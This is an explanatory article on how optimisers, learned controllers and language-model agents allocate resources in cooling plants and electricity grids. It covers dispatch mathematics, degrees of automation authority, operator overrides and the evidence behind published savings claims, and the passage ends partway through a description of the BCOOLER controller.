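# Can AI systems be trusted to allocate physical resources and run infrastructure better than people?

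## What is handed over when an algorithm allocates resources

Algorithmic resource allocation uses software to decide, or help decide, how physical supplies and equipment serve competing needs. The software may determine which power stations run, how hard a building's cooling plant works, when pumps start or which route a refuse lorry takes. It acts through operational technology, the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. NIST, the US standards institute, includes industrial control, building automation and transport systems as examples in its glossary entry *operational technology* (2016). This differs from office computing, where a mistake rarely breaks a pump or leaves a district without water.

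Whether software allocates resources better than people do depends on exactly what people hand over to it, as a small decision shows.

### One decision in a cooling plant

A large building may have three chillers, which are refrigeration machines that cool the water used to cool the air. Every few minutes a person or a controller has to decide how many to run. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) ranks this as the most important control in a cooling plant, because chillers draw the most power. The right number depends on the load, which is the heat the plant must remove, measured in tons (one ton is roughly 3.5 kilowatts). In a plant that Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, one chiller uses less energy than two at a load of about 200 tons, but more at 800 tons.

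The state is everything about the plant and its surroundings that is relevant to the decision at a given moment. Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane represented it by 50 sensor readings, including temperatures, water flows and which machines were on, refreshed every five minutes. *The Parametric Cost Function Approximation* (2022) divides a state more generally into physical resources, information such as prices and weather, and beliefs about quantities not known exactly. In a chiller plant, one such belief might be an estimate of how much capacity a machine has lost to scale and dirt.

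The decision has twelve parts, including the number of chillers and pumps to run and several setpoints. A setpoint is a target value that a lower-level controller tries to hold. For example, if a chiller's setpoint is water at 44°F, the chiller's own controller tries to keep the water at that temperature. The objective function is the quantity the algorithm must minimize or maximize, here the whole plant's energy use. A constraint is a limit that the decision must respect.

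Some constraints apply to settings, and software can guarantee those by never issuing a setting outside the allowed range. Others apply to results, such as a maximum temperature for the water in the supply pipe, and software can meet those only as far as its forecast is right. Deciding how many chillers to run depends heavily on forecasting. To limit wear, the plant's rules allowed a chiller to switch on or off at most once every two hours, so anyone turning one off needed to know whether the others could carry the load for the next two hours. Feedback is information about what a decision did. Five minutes later, new readings show whether the water stayed cold, and the next decision can correct the last.

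In symbols, the problem is to find a policy, a rule that turns each state into an action, that maximises

E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T], subject to x ≤ aₜ ≤ y and c(sₜ, sₜ₊₁, …) ≤ u.

Here rₜ is minus the energy used in step t, aₜ is the set of settings, sₜ is the state, c is some function of later readings (the highest temperature, say), and x, y and u are the limits. E is the expected value, meaning the average over all possible weather and demand, weighted by probability. *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control* (2019) sets out the same structure for any series of decisions under uncertainty, but adds the outside information that arrives after each decision and a transition function that describes how the system moves from one state to the next. Scheduling power stations or refuse lorries is a problem of the same form, with different variables and limits.

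Writing the specification is laborious. The building managers could tell whether a particular situation broke a rule, but they could not list all the rules beforehand, and nobody had previously needed them to. The specification eventually had 59 constraints on settings and 24 on results, and these sometimes conflicted so badly that no action was permitted. An experienced operator has this knowledge without writing it down. Software has only the part that somebody wrote down or that the data happen to reveal, so people hand it an incomplete description of the decision.

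### Three kinds of system

Engineers write the objective function, the constraints and the behaviour of the equipment as equations, and an optimiser searches for the best answer the constraints allow. Even an exact calculation gives the wrong answer if the equations omit something that matters or the inputs don't match the real system.

A learned controller gets its behaviour from data or from trial and error, so engineers do not need to develop the detailed physical model of each building that an optimiser would need. It works well in conditions like those it was trained on, but can go wrong when conditions change from those in training, which is called distribution shift.

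A language-model agent is a large language model that can call tools and take a series of actions towards a goal, which its user may state in ordinary words. It can draw on written knowledge that nobody has turned into equations, but it can also produce a plausible falsehood and act on it. Developers usually build randomness into such models, so the same input can produce different outputs, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with agencies from the US and six other countries. CISA and its partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology. This judgement dates from December 2025, and the technology is changing quickly. It also concerns safety decisions specifically, and CISA and its partners expect language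 models to be useful in business planning.

Real installations combine these kinds of system. A learned forecast can feed an optimiser, and an agent can call an optimiser as a tool. In the cooling plant above, a hand-written rule picked the number of chillers and the learned model chose the other settings, because the effects of switching a chiller on or off last much longer than those of changing a flow rate.

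### Degrees of authority

The same algorithm can have very different powers, depending on what stands between its output and the equipment.

| Degree | What the algorithm produces | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | An estimate, such as the cooling load in two hours | A person or an existing rule decides what to do about it |
| Recommending | One or more proposed actions | An operator picks, changes or ignores them and carries out the choice |
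| Acting after approval | An action ready to run | An operator approves it and the software carries it out |
| Supervisory control | Setpoints | Existing equipment controllers carry them out |
| Full closed-loop control | Commands to the equipment itself | The commands take effect with no approval and no older controller in between |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales like this to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. More recent scales divide the range differently. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) starts with observing, then moves through acting after approval and acting alone within set bounds to delegating authority to other agents, which the table does not include. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names its levels after the user's role. At the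 last level, the user is an observer with an activity log and an emergency off switch.

A single ladder is a simplification, because whether a person approves each action is separate from how much the system controls. Supervisory control counts as closed-loop control if the setpoints take effect without a person approving each one. Control engineers also use "closed-loop" for any device that corrects itself by feedback, such as a thermostat, regardless of approval. Luo and colleagues' system was closed-loop in the first sense, because once an operator switched it on, it sent setpoints every five minutes without further approval. It left the equipment controllers in place. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that it returned control to the plant's old rules when it could find no safe action.

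*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what can be handed over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can range from manual to fully automatic. A grid control room might automate the first two almost completely and leave the last to its staff. *AI for the Grid*, a policy analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that grid operators are sceptical of AI for critical decisions and prefer to keep it in an advisory role.

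### Why evidence at one degree does not settle the next

An algorithm's track record reflects both the algorithm and whatever layers were between it and the equipment. If one of those layers is removed, the record covers only the earlier arrangement.

The step from forecasting to choosing is the least obvious case. Cooling plants usually run on fixed rules, which tend to produce the same settings repeatedly. A model trained on years of such data can predict energy use accurately from weather and load while ignoring the settings, as Luo and colleagues found with early versions of theirs. Its forecasts would pass a test against the historical record, but it could not predict the effect of raising the water temperature by two degrees, which is the kind of prediction needed to control the plant.

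When an algorithm only advises, the log of executed actions can make it look safer than it would be on its own. If an operator rejects one bad proposal in every fifty, the log looks clean, but the algorithm would have carried out the bad proposal without the operator. An operator may also come to approve every proposal unread, which in effect gives the algorithm closed-loop control. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" by disengaged users as an open problem.

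When an algorithm acts without human approval, problems can escalate before operators notice them, which is why CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human work and can place new coordination demands on the operator. A person who has only been watching may also struggle to take over. MITRE, a US research organisation, cites 1995 work by Endsley and Kiris in which people who had been working with full automation performed worst after it failed. Trials in which the automation never fails would not reveal this weakness.

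The last step, from setpoints to direct commands, removes the older controllers. The building management system in the cooling plant ran its own safety checks and could alter the algorithm's actions before passing them on, so any good record was partly due to those checks.

Lower-degree trials are still useful. Bad results are fairly good evidence against moving to a higher degree, since there is little reason to remove the experts if they keep rejecting an algorithm's proposals. Good results justify another trial at the next degree, and some operators treat them that way. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) discusses GridOptions, a tool that proposes ways to relieve overloaded power lines in a transmission operator's control room. Staff there keep full control of the grid, and the framework holds back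 more advanced modes until the tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable in its present one. An algorithm can also be moved to a lower degree. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) adapts an agent trained to run a grid alone into an adviser whose actions an operator must confirm. This lowers the stakes of a single error, but an agent that acts well alone may not give advice that people can judge in time.

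### What "better than humans" leaves open

The baseline is the person, rule set or older controller against which a new system is measured, and changing it can reverse the conclusion. A plant might use 100 units of energy a day under an average operator, 90 under its installed rules and 85 under the best expert available. An algorithm that uses 87 does better than the operator and the rules but worse than the expert, so a headline writer could accurately report either result.

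In infrastructure, a new algorithm often replaces older software rather than a person. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *Automation* (2003), defines automation as a device or system independently doing what a human formerly did. By that definition, many plants automated long ago. The commercial cooling trials compared a learned controller with installed rules that engineers had already tuned. Such a trial can show improvement over existing practice, but it gives no direct evidence of how the controller compares with a skilled human operator.

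Someone also has to choose the measure that the algorithm optimises. Average cost is the usual choice because it is easy to record. A hospital may care more about the worst case, such as the hottest room on the hottest afternoon, and a water company about how quickly service returns after a pipe bursts. These measures can conflict. Running fewer chillers saves energy on most days but leaves less spare cooling if one fails. Fairness can conflict with all of these measures. RAND, a US research institute, points out that diverting electricity from older, less efficient homes might maximise a grid's performance. An objective function that counts only total performance leaves out the harm to those households unless somebody adds a term for it.

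### Ordinary days and rare harm

An average can also hide the outcome that matters most. Suppose a controller saves $1,000 a day compared with its baseline but adds a one-in-10,000 chance each day of an accident costing $5 million. The expected cost of the accident is $500 a day, so the controller still saves $500 a day on average. Whether anyone should accept it depends on who would bear the accident and whether the $5 million represents a wrecked machine or injured people. A three-month field trial would probably not reveal this risk. The accident would happen about once every 27 years on average, so about 99 in 100 such trials would miss it and show a saving of $1,000 a day, twice the true figure.

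NIST and CISA define risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The expected value in the cooling plant's formula also combines the two, but it allows many small savings to offset one disaster. *Stochastic Optimization with Parametric Cost Function Approximations* (2017) uses only expectations in its standard model of sequential decisions and leaves out risk measures, which can give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Engineers can instead add a constraint against a feared outcome. This works for dangers that someone foresaw and that the forecast can detect in time, but a learned controller's forecast is least dependable where data are scarce. RAND warns of erratic decisions in natural disasters and other emergencies that the training data represent poorly.

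People also fail in emergencies, sometimes badly, and their record on rare events is no easier to measure. An algorithm can deserve trust without being free of serious accidents, but trusting it requires evidence about both ordinary performance and rare serious harm, measured against the same baseline and at the degree of authority it will actually have. Meter readings can provide evidence of ordinary performance within a season or so. Assessing rare serious harm requires deliberate tests of failures and emergencies, as well as far longer operating records than a single site can provide.

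## Mathematical optimisation and electricity dispatch

Grid operators have used mathematical optimisation for much of their daily allocation work for decades. In much of the United States, an independent system operator runs a region's high-voltage grid and its wholesale electricity market. PJM does this from the Mid-Atlantic coast to Chicago, MISO in much of the central US and CAISO in most of California. Power station owners submit offers, and the operator's software chooses which to accept. The grid itself stores almost no energy, so output has to match demand continuously, and no line may carry so much power that it overheats.

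The operator's daily job has three parts. In unit commitment, the operator decides which plants start and when, mostly a day ahead because a large steam plant can need many hours to warm up. Economic dispatch sets how much each running plant produces, and the software repeats it every few minutes as demand changes. A security check tests whether the grid would keep working after the sudden loss of any one line, transformer or plant.

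### Economic dispatch and shadow prices

Economic dispatch in its basic form is a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective function and constraints are all weighted sums of the decisions. If plant g produces p(g) megawatts at c(g) dollars per megawatt-hour, can produce at most M(g), and demand is D, the problem is to

minimise Σ c(g)·p(g), subject to Σ p(g) = D and 0 ≤ p(g) ≤ M(g).

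Each power line adds a constraint that the flow along it must stay within a limit.

Suppose demand is 150 MW and two plants can each produce up to 100 MW. Plant A costs $20/MWh and plant B costs $50/MWh. The cheapest dispatch runs A at its full 100 MW and takes the other 50 MW from B, for a total cost of 100 × 20 + 50 × 50 = $4,500 an hour. If the line from A can carry only 80 MW, A drops to 80 MW, B rises to 70 MW and the total cost rises to $5,100 an hour.

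The line's shadow price is the amount that one more megawatt of capacity would save. With an 81 MW line, A would supply one more megawatt-hour each hour and B one fewer, which saves $50 − $20 = $30, so the shadow price is $30/MWh. B's own capacity has a shadow price of zero because B has 30 MW to spare. US markets build their electricity prices from shadow prices. Here, one more megawatt-hour costs $20 on A's side of the line and $50 on the customers' side, and the difference is the line's shadow price. CSIS puts the US cost of full lines, known as transmission congestion, at over $20 billion a year.

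### When the limit is wrong

Suppose the line can really carry only 70 MW, perhaps because hot, still air is not cooling it well. The software has a limit of 80 MW on file and sends 80 MW, so the plan it calculated as optimal overloads the line by 10 MW.

| Limit in the software | True limit | A | B | Cost per hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MW | 80 MW | 80 MW | 70 MW | $5,100 | Line exactly full |
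| 80 MW | 70 MW | 80 MW | 70 MW | $5,100 | Overload of 10 MW |
| 70 MW | 70 MW | 70 MW | 80 MW | $5,400 | Line exactly full |
| 80 MW | 90 MW | 80 MW | 70 MW | $5,100 | 10 MW unused, at a cost of $300 an hour |

Optimisers push to the limits they are given, so errors in those limits matter. In a linear program, the permitted plans form a shape with flat sides, and a cheapest plan always lies at one of its corners, where some of the limits are met exactly. A cautious person working by rule of thumb might keep the line at 65 MW and never discover that the number on file is wrong. An optimiser will use the full 80 MW in every hour when A's power is cheaper. On a grid with thousands of lines, some of the limits on file will be too high, and the optimiser tends to load those lines in particular because the extra capacity appears to lower the total cost.

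Operators have traditionally used fixed, conservative line ratings, which waste capacity in cool or windy weather, as in the last row of the table. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity markets, now requires ratings that adjust for air temperature, according to its *Supplemental Notice of Technical Conference on Increasing Market and Planning Efficiency* (2026). Some newer tools use machine learning to estimate a line's capacity from local wind as well. More accurate ratings save money but use up slack that once absorbed other errors.

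The demand forecast is another input that can be wrong. MISO buys forecasts from several vendors, and its researchers trained a neural network to weight them according to when each vendor tends to err. In their abstract for the FERC conference, they report an average error 14% lower than the best single vendor's, and an error at the peak hour more than 40% lower. They tested the network on a limited period of past data and have yet to assess it in varied weather.

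### Unit commitment and whole-number decisions

A plant is either on or off, and a linear program cannot express that. Mixed-integer programming can, because it allows some variables to take only whole-number values. Let u(g,t) be 1 if plant g is on in hour t and 0 if it is off, and let v(g,t) be 1 if it starts up in that hour. With n(g) as the hourly cost of keeping the plant on and s(g) as the cost of starting it, unit commitment is the problem to

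minimise Σ [c(g)·p(g,t) + n(g)·u(g,t) + s(g)·v(g,t)], summed over all plants and hours,

subject to these constraints:

- Σ p(g,t) = D(t), so output matches demand in every hour.
- m(g)·u(g,t) ≤ p(g,t) ≤ M(g)·u(g,t), so a plant that is on stays between its minimum and maximum output, and a plant that is off produces nothing.
- −r(g) ≤ p(g,t) − p(g,t−1) ≤ r(g), which limits how fast a running plant can change its output.
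- v(g,t) ≥ u(g,t) − u(g,t−1), so switching a plant on incurs the start-up cost.

Real versions add minimum times for which a plant must stay on or off, and reserves of spare capacity.

The minimum output alone can cause difficulty. In the example with the 80 MW line, suppose demand falls to 100 MW and plant B cannot run below 60 MW. Customers need only 20 MW from B, but it has to supply 60 MW, so A drops to 40 MW and the hour costs $3,800. If B could run at 20 MW, the hour would cost $2,600.

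Solvers handle such problems with a method called branch and bound. The solver first drops the requirement that each plant be either on or off. With B "one-third on", its minimum falls to 20 MW and the cost to $2,600. This is a lower bound on the cost of any real plan, because removing a restriction cannot raise the best cost. The solver then splits the problem into two branches. With B off, the line cannot meet demand, so that branch is impossible. With B on, the best cost is $3,800. No other branches remain, which proves that $3,800 is the lowest possible cost.

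With many plants, the solver cannot examine every branch separately. Eldridge and O'Neill (2018), in *Revisiting MIP Gaps and Pricing in RTO-scale Unit Commitment*, built a test case based on PJM with 24,264 on/off variables, equivalent to 1,011 plants over 24 hours. The number of conceivable on/off plans has more than 7,000 digits. Bounds make the search possible by letting the solver discard a whole branch when the branch's lower bound exceeds the cost of a plan already found.

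### Surviving the loss of any one component

Engineers call the security check the N−1 criterion because a grid with N components must still work with any one of them missing. Suppose two identical parallel lines carry 50 MW each and can each carry up to 80 MW. If one fails, the other has to carry 100 MW. Unless the operator can relieve the remaining line quickly enough, the pair can safely carry only 80 MW in total.

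In the formulas, each possible outage k adds a constraint for every line l:

−F(l) ≤ Σ h(l,i,k)·q(i) ≤ F(l).

Here q(i) is the power entering the grid at point i (negative where customers draw power), h(l,i,k) is the share of it that would flow along line l after outage k, and F(l) is the line's limit. A thousand lines and a thousand possible outages give a million constraints for every hour. Most never affect the answer, so an operator's software can start with a short list of lines likely to overload and find a plan. It then tests the plan against the outages, adds any constraints the plan violates and solves again.

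Machine learning can help shorten that list. Researchers at GE Vernova, which makes power equipment and grid software, trained models on thousands of solved cases to predict which constraints would not matter. In their abstract for the same FERC conference, they report that this cut solution times by 87% in the best case. The method is fairly safe as long as the full outage test still follows, because a wrongly dropped constraint then leads to another round of calculation rather than a problem on the grid.

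### What the optimality gap proves

Market timetables rarely leave time to finish the search, so solvers stop when they can prove that the plan is close enough to the best one. The measure is the optimality gap:

gap = (cost of the best plan found − lower bound) / cost of the best plan found.

In the small example, the gap is about 32% when the solver has found the $3,800 plan but its lower bound is still $2,600. The gap falls to zero once the solver has ruled out the alternatives. If a day's plan costs $10 million and the gap is 0.1%, the solver has proved that no permitted plan is more than $10,000 cheaper, whereas no human dispatcher can offer a comparable proof.

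However, the proof applies only to the equations, not to how accurately they describe the grid. The plan that overloaded the 70 MW line had a gap of zero. In a more realistic example, some planning studies fix in advance when batteries will charge and discharge, which keeps the calculation manageable. Energy Exemplar, a software company, compared that shortcut with a model that optimises storage and power lines together, hour by hour. In its abstract in the FERC notice, the company reports that the two approaches produced different dispatch and congestion, and that the differences grew as the system relied more on storage. A solver could close the gap on both models without showing which was closer to reality.

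Plans with nearly the same total cost can also differ widely in who pays. They can start different plants and produce different prices, and Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren point out that this can change the surplus an individual plant earns. Eldridge and O'Neill measured the effect on their PJM-based case, which left out transmission and reserves. Under standard pricing, choosing one of the first 50 near-optimal plans instead of the optimal one shifted payments by 4.5% of system cost on average and by 18% at most. They warn that similar days will tend to produce similar shifts, so the effect may not average out over time. A different pricing method, which calculates prices as if plants could be partly on, cut the average shift to 0.19%. An operator can therefore reduce these shifts by changing the pricing rule, without a better solver.

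### What US markets gained from mixed-integer programming

Operators knew about mixed-integer programming long before they could use it. A 1989 report from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, called it "theoretically complicated and computationally cumbersome". Most operators instead used Lagrangian relaxation, which sets a price for output, schedules each plant separately at that price, and adjusts the price until total output roughly meets demand. Solvers improved sharply in the late 1990s, and the grid operator PJM switched to mixed-integer programming in 2004.

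PJM estimated the benefit by solving the same day-ahead market problems with both its old software and mixed-integer programming. According to FERC (2011), the new method saved about $60 million a year in production costs, as measured by the plants' offers. A 2010 paper by Andrew Ott of PJM, cited by Eldridge and O'Neill, puts the saving at $90 million a year. CAISO estimated that the switch saved $27 million a year and that running the solver until it reached a smaller optimality gap saved another $25 million. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Great Plains, expected a benefit of $103 million, but that figure includes the benefit of opening a day-ahead market.

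Both methods in PJM's test used the same offers and the same demand, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But the result is a difference between two calculations, and it does not include what happened on the grid the next day or what operators changed by hand. The baseline was also older software, so the savings show only that one optimiser beat another on ordinary days.

Better models have brought gains about as large as those from better solvers. A combined-cycle plant joins gas turbines to a steam turbine and can run in several configurations. MISO estimated that representing those configurations properly would be worth $34 million a year, according to slides that FERC (2020) published. Tighter equations cut solving time by 30%, according to the same slides. To encourage more of this work, FERC (2012) released a unit-commitment data set with model code for the industry to try.

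### Where operators still step in

Operators still override the software's results. In California they can issue an "exceptional dispatch", an instruction to a plant that the market software did not produce. CAISO's *Section 10 Market Manual Adjustment* lists constraints missing from the software's model as the main reason. Other reasons include fires near power lines, emergency help for neighbouring grids and, occasionally, failures of the software itself. Most of these are gaps in the model, which a better solver would not fix.

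Operators also adjust the demand figure the software must meet. Raising it makes the software commit more plants, which gives the operator a margin against a bad forecast. These adjustments are common enough that California's market monitor charted their average size by hour of the day over 2023–2025. MISO adjusts its day-ahead forecast too, especially in extreme weather. The New York operator is developing a tool to help its staff choose extra plants after the day-ahead market has closed, so it evidently expects to keep intervening.

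No single percentage captures how often this happens. One figure from California covers residual unit commitment, a step after the day-ahead market in which the operator makes sure that enough plants will be available. Operators there can add a margin for uncertainty in net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. CAISO (2026) reports that the adjustments aimed at the 97.5th percentile of that uncertainty, a level that net load should exceed only one time in 40, on just 4% of days. Operators may have made smaller adjustments on many other days. A FERC rule also requires each market operator to report every commitment that its staff initiate, with the size, place, time and reason, as Electric Energy Online describes. Those reports count extra plants but leave out changes to the demand figure, so even a national total would understate the human contribution.

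People also choose the penalty that a market optimiser applies when its solution exceeds a line's limit, and the same rule now requires operators to file these values with FERC. Allowing the optimiser to exceed limits at a penalty prevents it from returning no answer when the constraints conflict. A similar penalty usually applies to unmet demand, although deciding which customers to cut off in a shortage is a separate question.

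### Alternating current makes the problem harder

The formulas so far treat flows as simple sums. Real grids mostly carry alternating current, whose voltage rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second. Each bus, a point where lines, plants or customers connect, has a voltage V and an angle θ, which describes the timing of its voltage wave relative to the others. The power entering the grid at bus i is

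P(i) = V(i) · Σ V(j)·[G(i,j)·cos(θ(i) − θ(j)) + B(i,j)·sin(θ(i) − θ(j))],

summed over every bus j, where G and B describe the electrical properties of the lines. A second equation of similar form covers reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work but supports the voltage and takes up room on the lines. Alternating-current optimal power flow (AC optimal power flow) is the problem of minimising generation cost while satisfying both equations at every bus and keeping every voltage, line and plant within its limits.

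Market software commonly uses a linear approximation, which assumes that voltages stay at their normal values, angle differences are small and lines lose no power. The approximation is fast to compute but cannot detect voltage problems, so engineers need to check for those separately.

The full equations are hard to solve because they are not convex. In a linear program, any blend of two permitted plans is also permitted, and if no small change can improve a plan, no large change can either. Neither is guaranteed when the equations include sines, cosines and multiplied voltages. A plan halfway between two permitted plans may break a limit, and a solver can settle on a plan that is cheaper than all similar plans but not the cheapest overall. On/off decisions and thousands of possible outages make the problem much larger.

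### Neural networks as fast approximations

Neural networks can predict the solution directly from the demand at each bus. Researchers typically train them on thousands of cases solved with a conventional solver. Training takes a long time, but each prediction then takes a tiny fraction of the solver's time.

The speedup from using a neural network depends on how much of the physics is still calculated conventionally. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) compares two designs on 5,000 test cases. The first predicts the voltages and ran 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than the conventional solver, but its plans left small mismatches between generation and demand. The second predicts the plants' output, then uses a conventional power-flow calculation to find the resulting voltages and flows. It was only 40 to 140 times faster but met all of the demand. Both achieved at least 95.8%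 cost optimality, and their violations of operating limits were minor on average.

An average violation is weak evidence for a control room, because one badly overloaded line can matter more than a thousand clean cases. Cost figures can mislead too. In the two-plant example, a plan that sent 90 MW down the 80 MW line would cost $4,800, about 6% below the true optimum, because it breaks the limit. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) describes a neural network whose structure follows the layout of the grid. The network came within 1% of the optimal cost on every system in the study, but its predicted solutions were often infeasible. The largest violations were in the balance of power, at roughly 0.0001 to 0.01 "per unit", or 0.01 to 1 MW on the 100 MW base common in such studies. Errors this small may be easy to correct, but a grid cannot run on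 a plan that does not balance, so another calculation has to correct them.

Constraint violations can be much larger on larger grids. *LUMINA* (2026) tested one type of neural network on grids of increasing size, with a million test cases for each, and measured total constraint violation on a scale adjusted for the grid's layout. The score was about 0.06 to 0.17 on grids of 30 to 57 buses, 0.69 at 118 buses, 15.4 at 500 and 15.6 at 2,000. These scores are not in megawatts, and they come from a network trained to copy known solutions, so other training methods may do better. Still, success on a 30-bus grid is poor evidence that a network will work on a regional grid with many thousands of buses.

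Checking a proposed plan is much easier than finding one. An engineer can run a neural network's answer through a conventional power-flow calculation and see at once whether it breaks a limit. A neural network that provides a starting point for a conventional solver, or picks out cases for closer study, can therefore be useful even if it is often wrong.

### Grid foundation models

Developers train a grid foundation model on many grids and operating conditions, then adapt it to different tasks, instead of training a new network for each grid and problem. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory, who leads one such effort, says the models learn from voltages, power and frequency the way language models learn from text.

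The US government supports this work through the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI. On 22 July 2026 the Department of Energy announced nearly 300 projects across energy, basic science and national security (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes the grid projects, which aim to help manage operations, support operators in real time and speed up interconnection studies. An interconnection study works out whether the grid can accept a new power station or a large new customer such as a data centre, and what upgrades that would require.

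After the July round, the programme's second phase included a larger award for a grid foundation model. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a three-year, $14.2 million project to build a model that can simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours. The model is mainly meant for planning where and how to add new demand. An existing Brookhaven system, GridSearch, already uses a grid foundation model to screen thousands of possible connection points, according to R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS*. Officials also expect the new model to help utilities decide from day to day how to use wind, solar and conventional plants, Newsday reports.

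Hamann claims speedups of up to 1,000 times and says that data-centre studies that used to take months now take minutes, according to Stony Brook University's *Stony Brook AI Expert Highlights Grid Innovation at Genesis Mission Summit*. These are a developer's own figures, and they don't measure how often the model misses an overload. Planning is a sensible place to test this, since engineers can run a full physics simulation on the most promising sites before construction. They would also need to simulate a sample of the sites the model rejected and the scenarios it rated safe, because its mistakes there would otherwise go unnoticed. Daily dispatch leaves much less time for such checks, and operators have been slower to adopt AI there. In International Energy Agency surveys that CSIS cites, 70% of grid operators reported using AI for asset management and planning, but only 23% used it in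 daily operations such as load forecasting.

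## Learned controllers in cooling plants and grid switching

Grid operators have the resources to maintain physical models of their power stations and lines, but the owner of an ordinary building rarely can do the same for its cooling plant. Luo and colleagues point out that a detailed model takes substantial effort and is hard to justify for an older building. The model would also go out of date, because chillers lose efficiency over months as scale and dirt build up, then regain it after cleaning. A learned controller instead estimates the effect of each setting from the plant's records.

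### Model-predictive control and reinforcement learning

Model-predictive control uses a model of the plant to plan a series of actions over the next few hours. The controller carries out only the first action, takes new readings and plans again. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. Each action is given a numerical reward, and training makes the controller more likely to choose actions that lead to a high total reward.

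Suppose a plant has a cold-water storage tank. Filling it overnight, when electricity is cheap, costs $10, while producing the same cooling the next afternoon costs $30. A model-predictive controller has equations for the tank and chillers, along with forecasts of prices and weather. It calculates the cost of both plans, picks the $10 plan and starts a chiller. An hour later it repeats the calculation in case the forecasts have changed.

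Reinforcement learning can reach the same decision without equations for the tank. Many versions estimate a quantity Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. After each step, the software moves its estimate towards

r + Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just earned, s′ is the new state and a′ is the action the policy would take there. If the reward is minus the cost, an afternoon with an empty tank is worth −$30 and one with a full tank is worth $0. Filling the tank overnight therefore scores −10 + 0 = −10, and leaving the chiller off scores 0 − 30 = −30. The controller learns to fill the tank, but only after going through both kinds of afternoon. On a real plant, somebody pays for the expensive ones.

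*Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of a District Cooling Energy Plant* (Guo, Coffman and Barooah, 2022) examines a plant with several chillers and a storage tank. Model-predictive control of this plant requires solving a difficult mixed-integer program, because each chiller is either on or off and the equipment does not behave linearly. Reinforcement learning does the heavy computation during training, so each live decision needs only a small calculation. In simulation, the learned controller cut electricity costs by about 8% compared with a rule-based controller. Other researchers had reported similar savings from model-predictive control, so the advantage of reinforcement learning was easier computation rather than larger savings. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have no principled method for improving a trained controller that performs badly.

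### Google's data centres

The best-known early results came from Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the software could check whether a recommendation would break a limit. Data-centre staff decided whether to carry out the recommendations.

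The 40% in the title refers to cooling energy alone. Evans and Gao report a 15% reduction in total overhead, which is all the energy used by anything other than the computers. If the computers use 100 units of energy, cooling uses 6 and other overhead uses 10, cutting cooling by 40% saves 2.4 units. That is 15% of the overhead but only about 2% of the site's total.

The published evidence was a graph of one "typical day" of testing at a live data centre. PUE fell when staff switched the recommendations on and rose when they switched them off. This suggests that the recommendations had a real effect, but one day cannot show how much they would save over a year. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Lazic and colleagues criticised the claim in 2018 for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

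Google then let the software manage cooling at several data centres without approval, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Gamble and Gao (2018) wrote in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that operators had prompted the change because carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. The new system improved energy use per ton of cooling by 12% at first and by about 30% after nine months. Google had restricted it to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for reliability.

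These figures are measured against the data centres' own performance before AI control. This comparison cannot separate the controller's effect from changes in weather, computing load or equipment. Gamble and Gao also do not say whether the earlier period included months when operators were following the 2016 recommendations.

According to the published description, the 2018 system worked by prediction followed by optimisation, though people often cite it as a success for reinforcement learning. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the software picked the best combination that met the safety constraints. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it was more than predictive control. Luo and colleagues, however,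 call their own algorithm reinforcement learning and describe it as similar to Google's. Either way, the 2018 system was a learned controller, since its predictions came from data. It chose actions by searching within limits that engineers could set, rather than by using a network that outputs actions directly.

### How BCOOLER picks its settings

Luo and colleagues published much more detail about BCOOLER, the controller they built for commercial cooling plants. Apart from the number of chillers, which a hand-written rule sets, BCOOLER chooses the settings in these steps every five minutes:

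1. It takes 50 measurements from the plant and generates about 100,000 candidate actions, each a combination of 12 settings. Every candidate respects the limits on settings. Most are close to the current settings, and a few are further away.
2. Ten neural networks predict the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes for each candidate. They also predict the highest or lowest value that each restricted reading, such as a water temperature, would reach.
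3. The software removes candidates that the networks predict would break a constraint.
4. It ranks the remaining candidates by predicted energy use, with a penalty for uncertainty, and usually sends the best one to the plant.

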